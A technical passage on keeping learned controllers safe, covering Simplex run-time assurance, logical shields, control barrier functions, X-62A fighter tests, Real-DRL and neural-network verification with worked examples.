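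### The Simplex architecture

Run-time protection checks the policy's actions while the machine is operating. A common design is the Simplex architecture. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes its parts as a high-performance controller, which can be a learned policy, a high-assurance fallback controller, and a decision module that monitors the machine and switches between the two. At each step:

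1. The policy proposes an action.
2. The monitor works out where that action could take the machine before the next check.
3. If the fallback controller could still keep the machine safe from there, the switch lets the action through.
4. If it could not, the switch gives control to the fallback controller.

Engineers have to verify the monitor, the switch and the fallback controller, but they can treat the policy as a black box.

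The monitor's test is stricter than asking whether the machine is within its limits now. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state admissible if it satisfies every limit, and recoverable if the fallback controller can keep the machine safe from that state onwards. Take a vehicle heading for a wall at 10 metres per second, with brakes that can slow it by 5 metres per second every second. It needs

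10² / (2 × 5) = 10 metres

to stop. When it is 5 metres from the wall it hasn't hit anything, so its state is admissible, but it is no longer recoverable. If the monitor checks every half second, the vehicle can cover another 5 metres between checks at that speed, so the switch has to act 15 metres from the wall. On ice, where the brakes might slow it by only 2 metres per second every second, the vehicle needs 25 metres. It then hits the wall although the monitor, the switch and the fallback controller all worked as designed.

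Engineers also have to decide when the policy gets control back. According to *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019), it never does in the traditional design. The paper's version returns control to the network once it is safe, and uses the network's mistakes to retrain it. As a compromise, a latched design keeps the fallback controller in charge until the machine meets set criteria.

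### Designing the fallback controller

A fallback controller can be much worse than the policy at the machine's normal job, since it only has to bring the machine to a state it can safely keep the machine in. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of the automatic ground collision avoidance system on fighter jets. When the system predicts that the aircraft will hit the ground, it rolls the wings level and pulls up. It does this whether the pilot has fainted or is looking the wrong way, and would do the same if a neural network were flying.

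Some researchers rest most of the safety proof on the fallback controller and the switch, but a fallback controller good enough for a complicated machine may itself be hard to verify. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, show that checks during operation can replace a proof made in advance. A monitor can, for example, take the policy's proposed action, add a complete escape plan and test whether the whole sequence stays within the limits. If it does, the machine carries out the action and stores the plan. If a later proposal fails the test, the machine follows the last stored plan. In one of the paper's case studies, groups of simulated F-16s steered by neural networks avoided collisions even though the networks occasionally gave unsafe commands.

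This removes the need to trust the fallback controller, but the check still needs a correct prediction of how the machine will move, and the stored plan has to end somewhere safe.

### Shielding by a logical specification

Some limits are rules about the order of events, so engineers write them in a formal logic. A shield is a component that blocks any action that would leave the machine without a guaranteed way to keep the rules.

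Suppose a plant has two pumps, A and B, and three rules:

- at least one pump must always run;
- no pump may run for more than five steps in a row;
- a pump that stops must rest for two steps.

Pump A has run for four steps, and the policy proposes stopping pump B. That breaks no rule on the next step, because A can run for a fifth step. But the shield blocks the proposal because, on the step after that, A would have to stop while B is still resting, leaving the plant with no pump running.

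To build the shield, a program checks every combination of pump states and running times. It first marks those that break a rule. It then marks those from which the plant cannot avoid a marked combination, and repeats this second step until it finds no more. If the environment can also act, for instance by making a pump fail, the program has to assume that the worst event in its model will happen. During operation, the shield only needs to look up which actions lead to unmarked combinations. It can remove the others before the policy chooses, or replace a bad choice afterwards.

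The guarantee is exact for the model, and the method suits on-off decisions such as starting pumps, chillers or trains. But the number of combinations grows very quickly. Ten pumps with eight possible conditions each have about a billion combinations, and a continuous quantity such as temperature must first be divided into bands. The shield also doesn't account for failures that the engineers left out of the model.

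### Control barrier functions

For speeds, distances and temperatures, engineers often use a control barrier function. This is a function h of the machine's state that is positive inside the safe region, zero at its edge and negative outside. For a temperature limit, h can simply be the number of degrees left. The filter restricts how fast this margin shrinks, so the machine approaches a limit more and more slowly. For a controller that acts in steps, the condition is

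h(next state) ≥ (1 − α) × h(present state)

where the engineer chooses α between 0 and 1. With α = 0.5, every step has to preserve at least half of the margin.

Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control*, give the formula that finds the smallest correction to an action. If the policy proposes the action u_policy, the filter sends the machine the action u that solves

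minimise ‖u − u_policy‖²

subject to: u satisfies the barrier condition for every limit

If the proposed action already satisfies every condition, it goes through unchanged. For many machines the conditions are linear in u, so finding the smallest correction is a quadratic program like the one in linear MPC, but much smaller because it covers a single step.

Suppose a room must stay at or below 27 °C and is now at 26 °C. The margin is 1 degree, so a filter that preserves half of it allows at most 26.5 °C at the next step. The filter's model has the room warming by 1.2 degrees a step without cooling:

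26 + 1.2 − cooling ≤ 26.5

cooling ≥ 0.7

The policy proposes 0.3 degrees of cooling, and the filter raises this to 0.7. Without the filter, the room would reach 26.9 °C, which is within the limit but leaves very little margin for the next step.

Now suppose that more people have come in and the real heating is 2.0 degrees:

26 + 2.0 − 0.7 = 27.3

The filter has solved its problem correctly, but the room still exceeds the limit. A faulty thermometer can have the same effect. If it reads 26 °C when the room is at 26.8 °C, the temperature also reaches 27.3 °C, even though the heating is the modelled 1.2 degrees.

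An engineer who expects heating of up to 2.0 degrees can build that figure into the filter, which would then require at least 1.5 degrees of cooling. This works only if the cooler can supply that much. Suppose its maximum is 1.0 and the heating stays at 1.2. The filter requires 0.7 on the first step, and the room reaches 26.5 °C. It requires 0.95 on the next step, and the room reaches 26.75 °C. It then requires 1.075, which the cooler can't deliver. This filter lacks the recursive feasibility that engineers want from MPC, and a valid barrier function has to provide it by accounting for the actuators' limits. Here the engineers would need another way to protect the room, such as switching off some of the equipment that heats it.

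Researchers can also try to prove a barrier condition for the neural network itself, but a filter doesn't need such a proof.

### Learned policies in a fighter aircraft

The US Air Force has tested learned policies inside independent limits on the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 that it modified so that experimental software can fly it. AFRL, the Air Force's research laboratory, reports 12 flights in December 2022, shared with the Air Combat Evolution programme of the defence research agency DARPA. AFRL's software fought simulated aircraft at long range, and DARPA's fought them at close range. In September 2023 the X-62A flew practice dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. According to Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI flown fighter jet* (2024), DARPA's programme had made 21 test flights by then, and the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at up to 1,200 miles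 an hour.

Most official accounts refer only to artificial intelligence or machine learning, but Shield AI, one of the companies involved, says in *Autonomy for the World* that its policies learned by reinforcement learning in millions of simulated dogfights a day, against steadily improving opponents. It also says that it used the method "where appropriate", so other techniques may have chosen some of the actions.

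The aircraft's main protection was a system of safety trips that dates from the late 1990s, long before the learned policies, and monitors more than 200 limits, The Air Current reports. When the aircraft approaches a limit, the system disengages the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and hands control to a safety pilot. This is close to a Simplex design with a person as the final fallback. The test teams also set limits on the exercise itself. Shield AI's criteria included breaking off a dogfight if an aircraft descended below 10,000 feet or the aircraft came within 1,000 feet of each other.

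This arrangement let engineers change the policies quickly, because the safety argument did not depend on the network and did not have to be remade for each new version. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over the 21 flights. AFRL credits the safety trips with letting its team fly a policy, update it with the flight data and fly it again within hours. Early on, for example, pilots found that Shield AI's policy closed in too fast for a gunshot. Engineers added a constraint to the training, and the next tests went better.

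Kohler and Defense News both report that the safety pilots never had to take over in the dogfights. That is encouraging, but neither gives the number of automatic trips, which would show how often the policies approached a limit. The programme's managers also declined to say how many dogfights the policies won, and 21 flights are far too few to estimate the rate of a rare failure. The tests do show that a team can try out unproven policies on a fast aircraft, and the school's chief test pilot, Bill Gray, told The Air Current that the risk was no higher than normal for flying an F-16. An uncrewed aircraft would have no safety pilot, so it would need a fallback controller that can fly and land it.

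More recent tests have made the task harder. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) listed the lack of real-world sensors among the limits of X-62A testing. In April 2026, according to EIN Presswire's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, the aircraft used live infrared data to intercept a real T-38 jet. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 intercepts in eight flights but doesn't mention reinforcement learning, so these flights may not be evidence about deep RL. Safety pilots still fly on all such tests, according to New Atlas' *X-62A completes first fully autonomous air intercepts via live sensors*. Stassis (2026) reports in *Air Force begins piloted flights, autonomy tests for modified F-16s* that by July the Air Force had also begun piloted flights and autonomy tests on other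 modified F-16s.

### A safety filter against a hostile pilot

The X-62A's safety trips remove the policy from control, which ends the test. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) describe a gentler filter, Guardrails, in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*. They flew it on the same aircraft in September 2024, where it supervised a human pilot who deliberately tried to break the limits.

Guardrails has a backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn. It repeatedly simulates what would happen if the aircraft began this turn now, and calculates how close the aircraft would come to a limit on the way and whether it would end in a safe state. The smallest of these margins is h. Guardrails then mixes the pilot's command with the backup command:

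command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command

λ = e^(−βh), or 1 if h is negative

The engineer chooses β. With β = 3, the backup manoeuvre has a weight of 5% at a margin of 1, 55% at a margin of 0.2, and full control at a margin of zero. The pilot regains control gradually as the margin grows.

Guardrails completed all 14 test points in five flights. It kept the aircraft between 18,700 and 22,700 feet while the pilot tried to push through both limits, and kept it out of forbidden airspace. Singletary and colleagues say that it met the prescribed constraints in every test, but their measurements show that the aircraft exceeded the g-force limit by fractions of a g. The filter's commands stayed within the limit, but the aircraft overshot them because its response was more complicated than the filter's simple model. This is a much milder form of the heating error in the room example.

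In the altitude tests, the aircraft also bounced gently up and down near its limits as control alternated between the pilot and the filter. Guardrails began to intervene well before the lower limit, which reduced the pilot's freedom. During some tests the aircraft lost speed rapidly, and Singletary and colleagues suggest adding limits on its pitch and angle of attack. A filter protects only against the hazards its designers include, so an aircraft can stay within every limit on height and position while becoming too slow to fly.

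Singletary runs a company that sells this kind of safety technology, so independent tests would be valuable. The flights also don't show how Guardrails would handle a learned policy, which might exploit a gap in the filter that no human pilot would find. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) put a barrier filter around a policy trained by reinforcement learning, but only in a simulation of the X-62A. EIN Presswire reported that the Test Pilot School tested safety rules in April 2026 designed to keep autonomous aircraft within user-set limits, but it gave no results.

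### Real-DRL and learning on the machine

A policy doesn't have to be frozen if an independent component provides the protection. *Real-DRL* (Mao, Cai and Sha, 2025) applies this idea to let a policy learn on a real robot. (Sha is one of the originators of the Simplex architecture.) The system combines a learned "student", a "teacher" that computes its actions from a physical model, and a trigger that switches between them.

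The designers define a safe region and a smaller region inside it. The student controls the robot within the smaller region. When the robot reaches the edge of the smaller region, the trigger gives control to the teacher. The space between the two edges allows for delays in the sensors, computer and motors. The teacher updates its model with the latest sensor readings, calculates a new feedback gain and steers the robot back into the smaller region, where the student resumes control.

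The student also learns from the teacher's rescues. Real-DRL stores them separately from the student's own experience and uses more of them in training when the robot is closer to danger. It measures this by a number V, which is zero at the target state and 1 when the robot is close to the edge of the safe region. In its simplest form, the rule for a batch of five examples takes

5 × V, rounded up

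of them from the teacher's rescues. At V = 0.4 two of the five are rescues, and at V = 1 all of them are. Without such a rule, these examples would be scarce in training, since a robot that mostly behaves well seldom gets into trouble.

Mao and colleagues tested Real-DRL on a four-legged robot indoors. A policy they had trained in simulation with randomised friction and delays failed to keep the real robot within the safety limits. With Real-DRL, the robot stayed within them, including when people kicked it or dropped a weight of about 4 pounds on its back. After 20 runs of 15 seconds each, the student could stay safe with the teacher switched off.

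They also compared several methods in a simulation of rough, icy ground with obstacles:

| Controller | Result | Travel time | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two earlier safe-learning methods | One robot fell, one collided | – | – |
| Run-time assurance | Fell | – | – |
| Neural Simplex | Collided | – | – |
| Teacher alone | Finished | 55.5 s | 26.8 kJ |
| Real-DRL | Finished | 45.3 s | 21.7 kJ |

Run-time assurance and neural Simplex both failed even though each has a fallback controller, so a fallback alone doesn't guarantee safety. Mao and colleagues blame fallback controllers whose models don't match the ground, and their teacher avoids this by updating its model. But the table gives only one outcome for each method, so we can't tell from it how often any of them would fail.

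Real-DRL's proof of safety also holds only if the difference between the teacher's model and the real robot stays below a set bound. Mao and colleagues accept that the difference can exceed that bound in conditions such as a snow squall, and they add a mechanism that estimates the difference and compensates for it. This makes the system more robust, but it requires good sensor readings and motors with power to spare.

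### Sensors and switching

A filter that uses the same sensors as the policy can fail at the same time. If a thermometer drifts, as one did in the BCOOLER trials, the false reading may lead the policy to take a dangerous action and the filter to approve it. *Embodied Foundation Models at the Edge* (Grover, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) lists drifting calibration and clocks among the main obstacles to running large models on robots for long periods. Separate sensors for the filter reduce this risk, but they cost money and can share other weaknesses with the policy's sensors, such as dependence on the same power supply.

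Switching controllers can also cause harm. *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) names sudden transitions as one of the two main problems of the Simplex architecture, along with the design of the switching rule. A backup PID loop, for example, can cause a sudden transition because it still measures the error while the policy is in control, and its integral term keeps growing. With Ki = 0.02, an error of half a degree over 100 steps produces an integral term of 1.0. If that corresponds to the cooler's full power, the loop commands maximum cooling as soon as it takes over, even if the room needs hardly any. Engineers prevent this by continually resetting the idle loop to match the action the machine is taking.

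Switching between two controllers at the wrong moments can make a machine unstable, even if each controller is stable on its own. Frequent switching also wears out equipment such as chillers. One remedy is to use two thresholds, for example by switching to the fallback controller at 26.5 °C and back to the policy only below 25.5 °C. Another is to set a minimum time between switches. Both keep the fallback controller in charge for longer.

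### Systems without a harmless shutdown

A wheeled robot can usually stop, and a building's control system can return to its old rules for a few hours, but a power grid has no comparable safe state. If a generator disconnects, others have to supply its load, and a blackout cuts power to hospitals, water pumps and traffic signals. The fallback for a learned policy has to be another working controller that can take over the grid in whatever condition the policy has left it.

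Suppose two identical power lines can each carry 100 megawatts, and a learned policy sends 70 megawatts down each because that is the cheapest plan. A filter that checks only the limit on each line would approve this. But if one line fails, the other has to carry 140 megawatts, and it may disconnect too before any controller can respond. The filter should instead cap the total at 100 megawatts, so that the grid can survive the loss of either line. Grid operators already keep this kind of reserve. A filter can enforce it on a learned policy, but it needs an accurate, current model of the network and has to block some of the cheapest plans.

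The same reasoning applies to a chemical reactor that keeps producing heat after its feed stops, or to an aircraft over a city. The fallback controller for either can be as hard to design as a good conventional controller, and engineers must finish it before they can safely switch on the policy.

### The price of tight limits

Every allowance for error reduces what the policy can gain. In the room example, planning for heating of 2.0 degrees instead of 1.2 raises the minimum cooling from 0.7 to 1.5, so on an ordinary day the filter would impose more than twice the cooling needed according to the model. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) notes that simple switching checks become overcautious when the calculated safe region is too small. Researchers are trying to reduce this loss by calculating larger safe regions during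 operation or using several fallback controllers instead of one.

The policy also saves nothing extra while the fallback controller is running the plant. If the policy saves 10% but runs the plant only 70% of the time, the overall saving is about 7%, assuming the remaining hours are similar. The loss may be greater in practice, because a policy often saves the most close to a limit, where the filter is most likely to intervene.

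Training the policy with its filter can help, since the policy then learns what it can achieve within the limits. But if the filter corrects every bad action and the reward doesn't penalise these corrections, training does little to discourage the policy from proposing such actions. The policy could then perform well in tests with the filter on but be dangerous as soon as the filter failed. Engineers can penalise each correction, and they can test the policy with the filter off, as Mao and colleagues did with their robot's teacher.

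A plant owner considering this arrangement should compare the filtered policy with the fallback controller alone, because the owner has to pay for the fallback controller either way. Mao and colleagues made this comparison in simulation, where adding the learned policy cut travel time by 18% and energy use by 19%. A gain that large could justify the extra complexity. If the filter has to be so strict that the gain falls to 2 or 3%, the fallback controller alone is probably the better choice.

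## The case for proof before deployment

Some engineers want more than a filter for systems without a harmless fallback state, such as power grids. If a controller's failure could kill people or black out a region, they want a mathematical proof before deployment that the controller meets its requirements in every state within a defined range.

Advocates of proof before deployment argue mainly that tests only sample the range of inputs a controller could receive. Engineers had tested an aircraft collision-avoidance system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but in *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) consider this insufficient for a version that uses neural networks. The inputs vary continuously, so there are always untested values between the tested ones. Statistical methods can use test results to bound how often a controller fails, but a proof has to rule out failure across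 the whole range.

### The network and the machine

Network verification establishes what a network can output for a given set of inputs, while closed-loop verification establishes how the network and the physical system behave together over time. For example, an engineer might prove that a vehicle's network always commands full braking within 10 metres of a wall, but whether the vehicle stops in time also depends on its speed, its brakes and the road surface.

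*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) includes a power-grid benchmark in which a network proposes generator outputs and voltages for a given electrical load. Verification tools check whether the proposal stays within a tolerance on power balance, line limits, generator limits and voltages for every load near a known one. A proof would cover the proposed operating plan, but it wouldn't show what the grid does in the seconds after a line fails.

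### Checking every input to a network

Many networks consist of weighted sums and a simple function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Take a network with one input and two ReLUs:

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5), with x from 0 to 1

The first ReLU always outputs x, since x is never negative. When x is below 0.5, the second outputs 0, so y equals x. Otherwise the second outputs x − 0.5, so y equals 0.5. Therefore y always lies between 0 and 0.5. This proof covers every input, including the infinitely many that testing would miss.

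Within each case the network is a linear formula, which a computer can check quickly. But n ReLUs can produce up to 2ⁿ cases, which is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 ReLUs. Katz and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network.

Their program, Reluplex, avoids checking most of the cases. It searches for an input that violates the requirement, using an extension of the simplex method, a standard way of solving linear inequalities. It temporarily allows mismatches between the values before and after a ReLU, then corrects them one at a time. It splits a ReLU into its two cases only if five corrections haven't resolved the mismatch. Splitting about 10% of the ReLUs was often enough to resolve the rest. If no violating input exists, the requirement holds for every input in the set.

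Katz and colleagues tried this on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. It advises a weak or strong turn left or right, or reports that the aircraft is clear of conflict. The original system looks up its advice in a table of over 2 gigabytes, which may be too large for certified aircraft computers. An early prototype replaced the table with 45 networks that together need less than 3 megabytes. Each network has six hidden layers, 300 ReLUs, five inputs (the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds) and five outputs, one score for each possible advisory.

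| Property | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 45 | Proved for 41, timed out on 4 | 110 hours for the 41 |
| If it is directly ahead, the network never reports "clear of conflict" (two versions) | 42 for each | Proved for all | 7.8 and 3.5 hours |
| If it is near and approaching from the left, the network advises a strong right turn | 1 | Proved | 5.4 hours |
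| If vertical separation is large, the network never advises a strong turn | 1 | Timed out | – |
| If vertical separation is large and the last advice was "weak left", the network repeats it or reports "clear of conflict" | 1 | Found a counterexample | 11.1 hours |

The counterexample confirmed a fault that simulations had already suggested. For another property, the requirement was at fault. The team had expected that "clear of conflict" would never be the worst-scoring advice when the other aircraft was far away and slow, but 35 networks did not meet this requirement. The engineers decided the behaviour was acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice.

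Verification tools have changed a lot since 2017. Most entrants in the 2026 competition use graphics processors, and the rules allow at most six hours for a whole benchmark. The competition's networks range from a few hundred parameters to 138 million, although the questions about the largest concern small changes to a photograph's pixels. Ladner and colleagues still describe neural network verification as an open problem.

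Engineers trained the ACAS Xu networks to approximate a table they had computed offline by solving Markov decision processes, as *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018) describes, so the networks aren't deep RL policies. Verification needs only the finished weights, so the same method would work on an RL policy of this size. But these results don't show how often policies trained by RL would pass.

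The networks also differ from the table more than the ten properties suggest. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) compared five of them with the table entry by entry. The networks agreed with 92–99% of the "clear of conflict" entries, but only 57–70% of those that advise a turn. Some disagreements may be harmless, such as a weak left turn instead of a strong one, and in the 2018 work the networks performed as well as the table in simulation. Still, a network can satisfy a list of proved properties and give different advice from the table in a large share of the situations where the table advises a turn.

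Boniol and colleagues avoid the approximation by storing each table's advice as a binary decision diagram, a compact chart of yes-or-no questions that merges identical branches. The diagram exactly reproduces the advice in all of the table's nearly 90 million entries, and a program can check a requirement against all of them. This is a strong alternative to a network if engineers already have a table, but it doesn't help with a walking robot, for which nobody has computed one.

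### How errors in the bounds grow

Because exact checks can be slow, many tools calculate a range that is certain to contain every possible output but may be too wide. This is called an over-approximation. The simplest method, interval arithmetic, tracks the lowest and highest value of each part separately. In the small network above, the first ReLU ranges from 0 to 1 and the second from 0 to 0.5, so interval arithmetic gives

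lowest y = 0 − 0.5 = −0.5

highest y = 1 − 0 = 1

The true range is 0 to 0.5. Interval arithmetic gives a range three times as wide because it combines values that cannot occur together. The first ReLU is 0 only when x is 0, while the second is 0.5 only when x is 1.

In a control loop, each step starts from the range that the previous one produced. Suppose a room is x degrees above its setpoint, the network chooses y degrees of cooling, and no other heat enters:

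next x = x − y

The room starts between 0 and 1 degree too warm. In reality it is at most 0.5 degrees too warm after one step and exactly at the setpoint after two. The calculated ranges behave very differently:

| Step | True range of x | Exact range of y, then interval subtraction | Interval arithmetic throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| 1 | 0 to 0.5 | −0.5 to 1 | −1 to 1.5 |
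| 2 | 0 | −1 to 1 | −2.5 to 2.5 |
| 3 | 0 | −1.5 to 1 | −5 to 4.5 |

If the limit is 2 degrees above the setpoint, interval arithmetic can't prove the room safe beyond the first step, even though the room never gets warmer than it was at the start. The middle column shows that an exact answer about the network alone doesn't solve the problem, because the subtraction still treats x and y as unrelated and so allows for full cooling in a room that needs none.

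Better tools track the relation between x and y. In this example, the second ReLU is never below 0 or above the line 0.5x, so y lies between 0.5x and x. The next x therefore lies between 0 and 0.5x, which gives the correct range of 0 to 0.5. α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 network competition, bounds each ReLU with straight lines in this way. Where the lines fit badly, it splits the inputs into smaller sets.

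### Closed-loop reachability

Reachability analysis repeats this calculation for the whole system. A tool starts with a set of states, bounds the actions the network could choose there, and uses a model of the machine to bound the states that could follow. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, call a controller certified safe up to a given number of steps if the resulting sets contain no unsafe states. The sets must also include the states the machine passes through between control steps, since the calculation could otherwise miss a vehicle hitting an obstacle between two steps.

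A proof can cover unlimited time if every state the machine could occupy after step k + 1 already belongs to the set for step k, because the machine can then never leave that set. The tool then only has to check that no state reachable up to step k is unsafe. If the calculated sets overlap the unsafe region, the controller may be dangerous, or the sets may include states the machine can't reach.

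An annual comparison called ARCH-COMP tests tools on such problems. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes four tools and 12 benchmarks. The controllers have at most a thousand neurons, five hidden layers, 12 inputs and six outputs. Engineers trained several of them to imitate a conventional controller, but used reinforcement learning for the navigation and spacecraft-docking problems.

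| Problem | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor with 12 states reaches a set altitude | Proved in 33 s | Proved in 3,466 s | Not proved |
| Robot avoids an obstacle, ordinary RL | Proved in 412 s | Proved in 135 s | Not proved |
| Robot avoids an obstacle, RL on sets of states | Proved in 2.3 s | Proved in 22 s | Proved in 7.6 s |
| Spacecraft stays below a speed limit, RL | Not proved | No result listed | Not proved |

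The quadrotor proof is impressive for a system of that size. It covers five seconds of flight, with starting positions and speeds within 0.4 of zero in each direction. But it assumes the drone starts perfectly level and not rotating, so it doesn't cover a gust that tilts the drone before the controller takes over. JuliaReach could prove the result only when the starting ranges were a hundredth as wide.

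In the docking problem, a small spacecraft approaches another and must stay below a speed limit that depends on the distance between them. The controller has just two hidden layers, and the equations of motion are linear. Simulations looked stable, but CORA's calculated set grew until it was useless. JuliaReach succeeded only after the range of starting velocities was halved. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the speed limit, a nonlinear function of position and velocity. On a benchmark with a pole balanced on a cart, CORA worked only when each of the four starting ranges was cut to 40% of its width, which leaves less than 3% of the original set.

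The two navigation controllers suggest that engineers who know they will need a proof can design the training to make it easier. One controller learned from individual states. The other learned from sets that represented the uncertainty about each state, which made the finished controller about 180 times faster for CORA to verify.

The tools also find real faults. Three of them showed that an aircraft controller could leave its permitted range. In the VerticalCAS benchmark, where networks tell a pilot to climb or descend, the tools checked an aircraft descending towards another about 130 feet below. The aircraft kept a safe distance for two of the four starting descent rates when the pilot always chose the middle permitted acceleration, but for only one when the pilot made the worst permitted choice.

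Some of those failures may have been ones that no controller could have avoided. Under the benchmark's equations, an aircraft that starts 129 feet above the other and descends at 25.5 feet per second will come within 100 feet after two seconds, even if the pilot immediately makes the strongest permitted climb. Engineers therefore need to identify a range of starting states from which safety is possible before they try to prove that a policy is safe.

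Sasaki and colleagues report that the tools solved essentially the same problems as in 2025. JuliaReach became several times faster on some of them, but the docking problem remained unsolved for another year.

### Lyapunov and barrier certificates

Engineers can sometimes avoid calculating every future set by finding a function that proves the result directly. A Lyapunov function V acts as a measure of how far the system is from its target. Over a chosen region, it must satisfy three conditions:

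- V = 0 at the target;
- V(x) > 0 at every other state x;
- V(next x) < V(x) at every state except the target.

If the region consists of all states with V below some value c, the system can't leave it, because V would have to rise. If the region is also bounded and the functions are continuous, the system approaches its target from anywhere inside. In the cooling example, V(x) = x works for temperatures from 0 to 1 degree above the setpoint. The stability proof for MPC uses the same idea, with the cost of the best plan as V.

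A barrier certificate proves that a system never enters an unsafe set, whether or not it reaches a target. Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, define it as a function B with these properties:

- B(x) ≤ 0 at every starting state;
- B(x) > 0 at every unsafe state;
- B(next x) ≤ λB(x) at every state that isn't unsafe, for some λ from 0 to 1.

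If B is zero or negative now, the third condition keeps it zero or negative at every later step. B is positive in every unsafe state, so the system can never reach one. The control barrier functions in run-time filters use a similar condition, but a certificate covers the policy's own actions, so nothing has to correct them during operation.

The room with a limit of 2 degrees has a simple certificate, B(x) = x − 1.5 with λ = 1. B is at most −0.5 at the start and positive above the limit, and it never rises because the network never heats the room. This proves safety for unlimited time, whereas interval arithmetic failed after one step.

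For a real machine, finding such a function is the hard part. Researchers often train a second neural network to serve as V or B. A verifier then searches for states that break one of the conditions, and the training procedure uses them to improve the function. The conditions cover only one step at a time, so a network verifier can check them without calculating a long sequence of sets. If training fails to find a certificate, the policy may still be safe.

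The certificates in Ladner and colleagues' competition are small. One benchmark has networks with 1,000 to 4,000 parameters and two to six inputs. Another, on the stability of a drone that moves in a vertical plane, has a network with 275 parameters. To keep that problem manageable, its designers replaced the drone's equations of motion with a small neural network trained to approximate them. A proof would therefore apply to the approximation, and before relying on it an engineer would still have to bound how far the approximation differs from the equations and how far the equations differ from the real drone.

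### Repairing a controller that fails

Retraining a policy to fix a verification failure changes the whole network and may introduce new faults. Blocking the last action before a violation may not prevent it, because the mistake that made it unavoidable can come much earlier.

Kresse and colleagues' program, ReachECO, looks for the earlier mistake. It works on controllers that divide the possible states into a finite number of cells and choose one fixed action in each. The procedure has four steps:

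1. Calculate the reachable sets forward until one leads to an unsafe state.
2. Look for another action in that cell that would keep the machine safe.
3. If there is none, go back one control step and look for an action that keeps the machine safe for one step longer.
4. Choose a single action for each cell that satisfies all the repairs found so far, then run the forward calculation again.

The repair changes only the selected cells. If the search gets back to the starting states without finding a solution, the program returns "unknown".

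Kresse and colleagues repaired five cruise controllers and proved that none would ever hit a car ahead travelling at constant speed. The proof applied to starting states covering about 96% of those they considered from which a collision was avoidable. The process took about 19 seconds per controller when the program was given only the definition of a collision, and about 2 seconds when it was also given the states that made one inevitable. The average reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861, so making these controllers safer didn't reduce their performance.

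Kresse and colleagues also certified three docking controllers, one of which needed changes in 3,309 cells, less than a thousandth of a percent of the total. This doesn't solve the ARCH-COMP docking problem, because the tools there had to verify an existing network without changing it, while Kresse and colleagues trained controllers of a type that is easier to analyse and then changed them.

Kresse and colleagues' third test, on a simulated car, shows why people disagree about the value of proof. The original controller had no unsafe behaviour in 1,000 simulated runs, but the analysis found a possible violation after three steps. Repairing 39 cells made the controller certifiable, though the simulated runs had almost never entered some of those cells. They can't tell whether the repair prevented a rare accident that testing missed or corrected a danger that existed only in the over-approximation.

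Lv and colleagues propose a way to update a safety proof when the environment changes. If someone puts a new obstacle in a robot's workspace, the old barrier certificate no longer covers every unsafe state. Their method keeps the original policy and certificate everywhere except in a box around the obstacle. Inside the box, it first adjusts only the last layer of the certificate network, which is a linear optimisation problem. If that fails, it also adjusts the local policy, and as a last resort it retrains both inside the box. It then checks that the system can move safely between the old and new regions.

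On four simulated control problems with five new obstacles each, the method succeeded every time. The first repair took between 50 seconds and about 16 minutes, and most later ones took less than 90 seconds. Full retraining usually did not succeed within its two-hour limit, and when it did, the local repair was 17 times faster on average. The repairs reduced the average reward by 16%.

Lv and colleagues also compared their method with a run-time shield. Over 200 runs of one problem with three new obstacles, the shield intervened 1,354 times and 97% of the runs succeeded, against 100% after the repair. This supports repair for obstacles that stay in place. But the machine has no valid certificate during the 16-minute repair, so if it can't safely stop and wait, it still needs an independent safeguard such as a filter.

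### What limits the use of proofs

Exact reachability is undecidable for sufficiently general hybrid systems, which combine continuous motion with sudden switches, so no algorithm can give the correct yes-or-no answer for all of them. Over-approximation gets around this by allowing a third answer, "unknown", which can frustrate an engineer whose controller looks safe in every simulation.

Computing time is a more common obstacle, because it can grow very quickly with the number of dimensions. Lv and colleagues check their certificate at the points of a grid and add a margin to cover the states between them. If a condition can change by at most 2 per unit of distance and no state is more than 0.01 from a grid point, a margin of 0.02 is enough. With 100 points per dimension, a system with two state variables needs 10,000 points, but one with 12 needs 10²⁴. Other methods don't use a full grid,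 but they often still need to split the starting set. CROWN-Reach split the quadrotor's starting set into 1,024 pieces.

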